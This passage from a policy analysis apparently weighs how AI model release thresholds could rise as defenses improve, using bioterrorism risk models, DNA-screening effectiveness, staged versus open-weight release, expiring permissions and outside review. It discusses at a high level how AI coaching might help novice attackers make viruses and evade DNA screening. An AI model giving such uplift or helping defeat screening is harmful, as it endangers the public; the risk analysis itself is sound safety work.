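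In this model, AI coaching raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are central results from thousands of simulations, so multiplying the numbers in the table doesn't reproduce them exactly. To bring deaths back to 2,000 a year, defenses would have to stop about 86% of the harm. They could do this by halving the success rate in practice, the chance of an epidemic and the deaths in an epidemic, which together would cut expected deaths to 1,750 a year.

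The inputs are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI coaching runs from about 1,000 to 305,000, a span of about eight doublings, while the worked example involves a change of two. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates, and some of their ranges did not overlap. Their combined medians rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000, so defenses would have to stop 75% of the harm to cancel the increase. For the experts alone, the medians rose from 5,000 to 7,000, and stopping 29% would be enough.

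Some of this uncertainty doesn't matter when the aim is to measure an improvement. If screening halves everyone's chance of success, expected deaths halve whether an epidemic would kill one million people or ten million. The model should therefore be more useful for tracking changes in defenses than for estimating the total risk.

That shortcut fails when a defense affects some attackers more than others. Suppose screening stops half of the attackers without biology PhDs and none of the attackers with them. With the central values in the table, screening would lower the risk of an attack by about 13% today. If AI coaching were available and mainly helped novices, screening would lower the risk by about 39%, because many more of the capable attackers would then lack PhDs.

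The model may also help attackers evade the screening. Righetti expects AI coaching to improve their success in practice, but leaves that input unchanged because the additional people who could make a virus would be less able than the current ones. Nobody knows whether these two effects cancel out. Righetti recommends testing how well DNA screening works in practice, and those tests would be more informative if the testers used the AI model in question.

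### Waiting for observed results

A more cautious rule, which is again an inference, would raise the threshold only after attacks had become less harmful. Cybersecurity has plenty of data on attacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. But those totals don't show how much of the rise is due to AI, or how many more attacks would have succeeded without better defenses. A company could learn more by installing a new filter in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing the number of successful attacks in each half.

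Engineered epidemics are too rare for counting them to show whether defenses work. If the yearly risk is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the risk is seven times as high, the chance is still 90%, so ten years without an epidemic would be almost no evidence that the defenses were working. A rule for raising biological thresholds has to rely on intermediate results, such as how many test orders for dangerous sequences DNA manufacturers refuse, or how quickly a surveillance system detects a simulated outbreak.

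Waiting two years for better evidence might delay ordinary users' access more than it protects them, because most sophisticated attackers in Commey's baseline find a substitute within a year.

### Access that can be withdrawn

A developer can learn from experience more safely if it can reverse the release. Staged release is already common, and Commey's model includes a penalty for irreversibility. One inference is that a threshold tied to defenses should rise first for models the developer runs on its own machines, and only later for open weights.

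Suppose a developer moves to step 5 believing that defenses stop 75% of the harm, and discovers after a year that they stop 50%. If it runs the model itself, it can return to step 4. Harm is then 16 units in the first year and 8 in each of the next four, totaling 48 over five years. If it released open weights, it can't withdraw them, so harm stays at 16 each year and totals 80. If the estimate had been right, the total would have been 40 in both cases.

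These figures assume that the developer notices the mistake and acts on it, and that nobody has stolen the weights. Commey adds that it is often unclear whether access controls stop the attackers who matter most.

The delay also affects some defenders the rule is meant to help. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders adapt a model to local needs, respond faster, share safety tools and depend less on a central provider. If these benefits are large, withholding the weights until defenses improve could slow that improvement. But Tse and colleagues accept that open weights lower the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers get access. A developer could reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders copies of the weights under contract, although each copy is another that somebody could steal.

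### Permission that expires

A threshold that rises when defenses improve should fall when they decay, but officials and companies may be slow to lower it. The American towns that lost their levee accreditation show how strongly people resist losing a relaxed rule they have come to rely on. Permission to release a model above the old threshold could therefore expire after a year unless new tests showed that the defenses still worked. The developer would then need evidence to keep the higher threshold, and no one would have to make the case for lowering it.

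This rule is an inference, though it fits the Berkeley group's warning that a risk model becomes obsolete without regular review. If a permission expired, the developer could restore the filters it had relaxed instead of shutting the model down. This would mainly hurt customers who had built products or research on the unfiltered version, and who could lose it because a government had cut its disease surveillance, which they couldn't control. Expiry would do little for open weights, because people would keep using their copies.

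### Who should judge?

Companies already have a reason to understate risk, and a threshold tied to defenses would give them another estimate to skew. For people without biology PhDs, Righetti's 90% range for success in practice is 10% to 70%. A developer that claimed screening had moved the true figure from the top of that range to the bottom could justify almost three more steps of capability under a constant-risk rule, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim.

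Several writers therefore want someone other than the developer to decide. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. Jackson and colleagues want developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies to agree in advance on what would halt or restrict a release. They note that the people who control AI systems are mostly not the ones cyberattacks harm, so public objections may take a long time to change safety standards.

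An independent panel could judge the defenses roughly as Righetti's reviewers judged the bioterrorism model. The reviewers gave ranges for every input, read summaries of one another's reasoning, and could then revise their answers. But they had seen Righetti's estimates before they started, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's. A panel deciding on a release should give its estimates before it sees the developer's.

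Outside judgment takes time and requires access to company secrets. It also isn't necessarily cautious. The American nuclear commissioners, for example, refused their own staff's request to rule out city sites. A regulator that had promised its country a lead in AI might be just as reluctant to say that defenses were too weak. Publishing the estimates and the reasons for each decision would at least let others check them.

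### Rivals who ignore the rule

All of these rules require a careful developer to give up something that a careless one keeps. If a rival has published the weights of a step 5 model, a developer that stays at step 4 prevents little of the harm from step 5, and its users miss out on the better model.

A rule could let developers match a rival's release that exceeds the threshold without raising the threshold. The exception would cover only the type of danger and the form of access in which the rival had already exceeded it. For instance, a rival's public chatbot would not justify publishing weights, and a rival model's strength in biology would not justify relaxing cyber filters. The next model would still have to meet the original threshold. Otherwise, each company could use the other's last release as a reason to go further. OpenAI's clause on rivals contains some of these conditions, but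 the full exception is an inference.

Laws could reduce the need for exceptions by binding every developer in a country. They would not bind foreign developers, and a law that covered only the largest training runs would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. *Small models, big threats* suggests that regulators also test what models can do. Regulators would have to run those tests before a small developer published its weights, when they might not know the model existed.
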